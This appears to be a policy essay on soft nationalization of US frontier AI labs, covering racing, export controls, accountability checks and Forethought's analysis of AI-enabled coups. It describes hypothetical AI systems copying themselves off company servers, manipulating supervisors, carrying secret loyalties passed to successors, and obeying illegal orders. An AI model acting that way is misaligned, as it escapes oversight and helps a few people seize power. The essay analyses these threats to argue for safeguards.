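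Suppose Northlight and a rival each finish a new model every 180 days, and each model helps to build the next. If Northlight alone waits 14 days each time, and the wait delays its next model by the same amount, it finishes about 3.8 models in two years while its rival finishes 4.1. If it waits 90 days, it finishes only 2.7 and ends more than a generation behind. If a law makes both companies wait, neither falls behind the other. A company therefore has good reason to ask for a much longer delay than it will adopt voluntarily.

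Competition also has some benefits for safety. Forethought points out that rivals examine each other's systems and may publish safety research to look more responsible. But a careful lab can't protect the public from a careless one, and each additional lab raises the chance that someone will build a system nobody can control.

### What a government may make worse

The researchers who train a model will usually be the first to notice problems with it, possibly before it is finished. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a powerful model might copy itself off the company's computers during training or manipulate the people supervising it. For a government-led project, she suggests an emergency channel based on CRITIC, a US system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and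 a half hours to less than one hour.

A lab that gradually comes under state control gets the secrecy of a government project but may not get a channel like this. The official its cleared staff report to may also have no authority to stop anything.

Military deadlines are another danger, because a department that fears falling behind will want new models quickly. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Forethought worries that pausing would be politically harder if the government had centralized AI development to beat China, even with a bigger lead. An openly legislated project could have the same problem if Congress founded it to win a race.

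Officials may also press labs to remove safeguards. A model that refuses an order is working as intended if its makers wanted it to refuse. Retraining it to comply could change its other behaviour too, so the new version would need testing. A lab adapting a model for an impatient military customer may not test it properly.

### Power to slow down, or power to get access

So far the levers have mostly given the government access to models. Defence contracts supply them to the military, the testing agreements let officials see them early, and rated orders could put the government ahead of other customers.

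The export control letter in June took one company's finished model offline for 18 days, but no government power is publicly known to have stopped a training run. The DPA's allocation power is poorly suited to stopping one, and a lab can decline to join a protected agreement to slow down. If the main dangers arise during training, or when a lab uses a model internally to build its successor, a power over public release comes too late to prevent them.

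Belfield describes what a working brake might look like:

1. A lab notifies the government before a large training run. Later, it also has to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe.
2. Regulators approve or reject the run, as they do with rocket launches.
3. Data centres report how their customers use them. An auditor can also send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared run.
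4. Regulators halt runs that break the rules, and a lab that refuses oversight isn't allowed to build up a large stock of advanced chips.

American officials have no general authority to do this to domestic labs. The scheme also depends on frontier training still needing enormous computing power. If a much more efficient method appeared, dangerous training runs could fall below the computing threshold.

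The administration doesn't currently seem to want to slow AI development. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton rejected a pause on more advanced models a few days before his appointment. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". A serious accident might change his mind, but it would then be much easier for him to legally obtain a model than to stop the next one.

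Proposals for laws that would let governments block AI models vary a lot in strength. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft that Anthropic gave to lawmakers. The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The last category covers misalignment, but it is hard to show that such a risk is imminent before it is too late to act.

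Amodei's November outline goes further and would also let the government block training when a model's safeguards were too weak for its capabilities. Some safety experts say the outline still wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

On misalignment, gradual state control is probably better than private control at preventing theft, and perhaps at informing officials about the models, but it does little about racing. A project openly created by legislation could do more. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, Congress empowers a board of technical experts to approve or reject the training of new models, and both staff and leaders can call an emergency pause. But a badly written law could create a project that races under government orders and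 has no rival to expose its mistakes, so the choice between gradual control and a legislated project depends heavily on what the law contains.

### Which checks the gradual route avoids

An openly legislated project has a clearer advantage in accountability. Most of the powers used in soft nationalization belong to the executive, and officials often exercise them through private letters, contracts and conversations.

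| Check | Openly legislated project | Gradual route |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriations | Congress votes on the budget and can attach conditions | Investors pay for most of the work, so Congress has little money to withhold |
| Confirmed officials | The law can require the Senate to confirm the project's head | Officials add AI to their existing jobs without a new vote |
| Inspectors general (watchdogs inside agencies) | They can audit the whole project and report to Congress | They can audit an agency's dealings with a lab, but not the lab's own decisions |
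| Public record | A statute, a budget and whatever reports the law requires | Often only what officials or companies choose to release |
| Courts | Judges can compare the project's conduct with its statute | It depends on the lever, and judges can't review most export control decisions |

Appropriations give Congress a chance to object before the government acts. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. It wanted the money through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate and bypasses the annual spending bills. House appropriators had a budget request to criticize, and they called the wider funding strategy "risky and uncoordinated". But a letter like the one that took Fable 5 offline costs the government almost nothing, so the government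 doesn't have to ask Congress for money before sending one.

Similarly, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force hold posts that normally need Senate confirmation, but the Senate didn't vote on the Force itself.

Chip exports show how long the public may wait to learn about government decisions. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which are both now on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Republican chairman of a House committee released the records on 19 November. Congress can therefore uncover undisclosed decisions even when the president's party controls it, but in this case the public learned the details six months late.

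A law doesn't guarantee openness either. Congress funded the Manhattan Project even though most of its members didn't know what it was. Inspectors general are also weaker than their legal powers suggest, since Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. The advantage of a statute is that Congress has to decide at the start how much power to grant and which checks to attach, whereas it may never get to make those decisions if the government gains control gradually.

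### How AI could help a small group take power

The missing checks would matter much more if AI could replace the people a government depends on. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the observation that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. It argues that AI far more capable than today's could remove this obstacle in three ways:

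- A leader replaces people with AI systems that obey him alone. In one of the report's scenarios, a military buys robot soldiers in a hurry and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. In some situations the robots then carry out his illegal orders.
- Somebody builds AI systems with a secret loyalty. A chief executive who has replaced his staff with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, until one of them ran military equipment.
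- A few people keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, hack the armed forces or plan a political takeover.

Forethought thinks a single project would make all of this easier. It would be closer to the government and have no competitors with the skill to detect a secret loyalty. It would also have less reason to sell its best models to outsiders, whereas a company in a competitive market has to offer them good models or lose business. The project's designers could add internal checks, but these would be policies that a powerful project could later ignore. Forethought's best guess is therefore that centralizing Western AI development would be bad overall, though it says this is very uncertain.

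On this argument, the gradual route looks better than a merger because it leaves several labs in place. Forethought also prefers partnerships between government and companies to nationalization. State oversight might reduce the danger from chief executives, whom Forethought considers the most likely source of secret loyalties.

Having several labs does little to spread power or check the government if the same few officials can tell every lab which safeguards to remove and none can realistically refuse. Forethought recommends contracts that let both the company and the government veto particularly dangerous projects or uses. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon objected to the company having this kind of veto, and an "any lawful use" clause leaves only the government with one.

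### Whether rivals, courts and investors are enough

One argument for the gradual route is that private companies have kept means of resistance that an official project would lack. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, went to court and won part of its case, and investors still bought its shares. If officials demanded something outrageous, a lab could tell the public, and its competitors would have the expertise to judge whether it was telling the truth. Voters also remain a check. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in November, and Lau and colleagues describe promises to investigate AI companies, chip exports and the industry's ties to the White House.

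These checks are the best argument against a merged project, but each has a weakness. A competitor may help the government punish a lab that refuses, as OpenAI may have done unintentionally with its own Pentagon agreement. Judges often defer to the executive on national security, and a company can suffer a lot of damage before they rule. Investors may support a lab that resists if it is growing quickly, but they could just as easily tell its managers to settle with an administration that can take its best product off the market.

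A lab weaker than Anthropic might have given in without telling anyone, leaving outsiders nothing to investigate. So the gradual route currently leaves more checks in place than a badly designed national project would, but fewer than a well-designed one could.

### Safeguards that have been proposed

**Limits on military use.** Congress could limit the military's use of AI by statute, which would bind the Pentagon even where a contract allows "any lawful use". A Senate panel has approved rules on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* recommends including such limits in the annual defence bill. A broad emergency waiver could defeat these limits. A secret legal opinion that defined surveillance narrowly could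 also defeat them, because few outsiders would see how the military used the model.

**Disclosing agreements** would address private bargaining. Forethought recommends giving information about a model's capabilities, uses and safeguards to legislators from all major parties, with redacted versions for the public. Congress could treat the government's agreements with labs the same way. For government shareholdings, a Senate defence panel has proposed an oversight board and mandatory briefings (Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*). But officials can classify an agreement, and a phone call to a chief executive may leave no record to disclose.

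**Sunset dates** make a power expire unless Congress renews it, so that emergency controls don't become permanent by default. The DPA's history suggests that renewal can become routine. The effect of a sunset also depends on whether it applies to the government's power or to a lab's permission to operate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework that would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress and have it reapproved every ten years. That would give elected politicians regular control over the labs, but it wouldn't limit the president's other ways of pressuring them, and a lab whose charter was about to expire might be less willing to refuse an official request. A sunset on export control orders against a particular model would protect the lab better.

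Using several AI suppliers can keep a secret loyalty or flaw in one lab's models from affecting everything the military uses. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Forethought warns that having several weapons makers offers little protection if they all build on AI from the same lab. Having several suppliers also doesn't restrain the government if they all have to accept the same terms.

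Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto of any of these measures, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in some AI rules but calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

**Labs can set rules on whom a model obeys** without waiting for Congress. A lab can write them into its model spec, the document that describes how it wants a model to behave, and train the model to follow them. Forethought suggests that models should obey the law, refuse to help insert secret loyalties and never serve one party's interests when they work for the government. Military systems should also need orders from several people, so that no one person can direct enough of them to stage a coup.

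These rules are meant to prevent an AI workforce from being loyal to one leader. They are hardest to apply when people dispute whether an order is legal. If the model accepts the executive's own interpretation of the law, the rules give little protection against the executive. If it defers to a committee, the committee could abuse that power. Forethought has no complete answer, but recommends testing models on a very large number of strange and controversial cases before anyone relies on them.

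A government that holds a copy of the weights could also retrain the model to ignore the rules, or demand a version without them. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards, but thinks this would be harder if they were already well established and barely reduced productivity.
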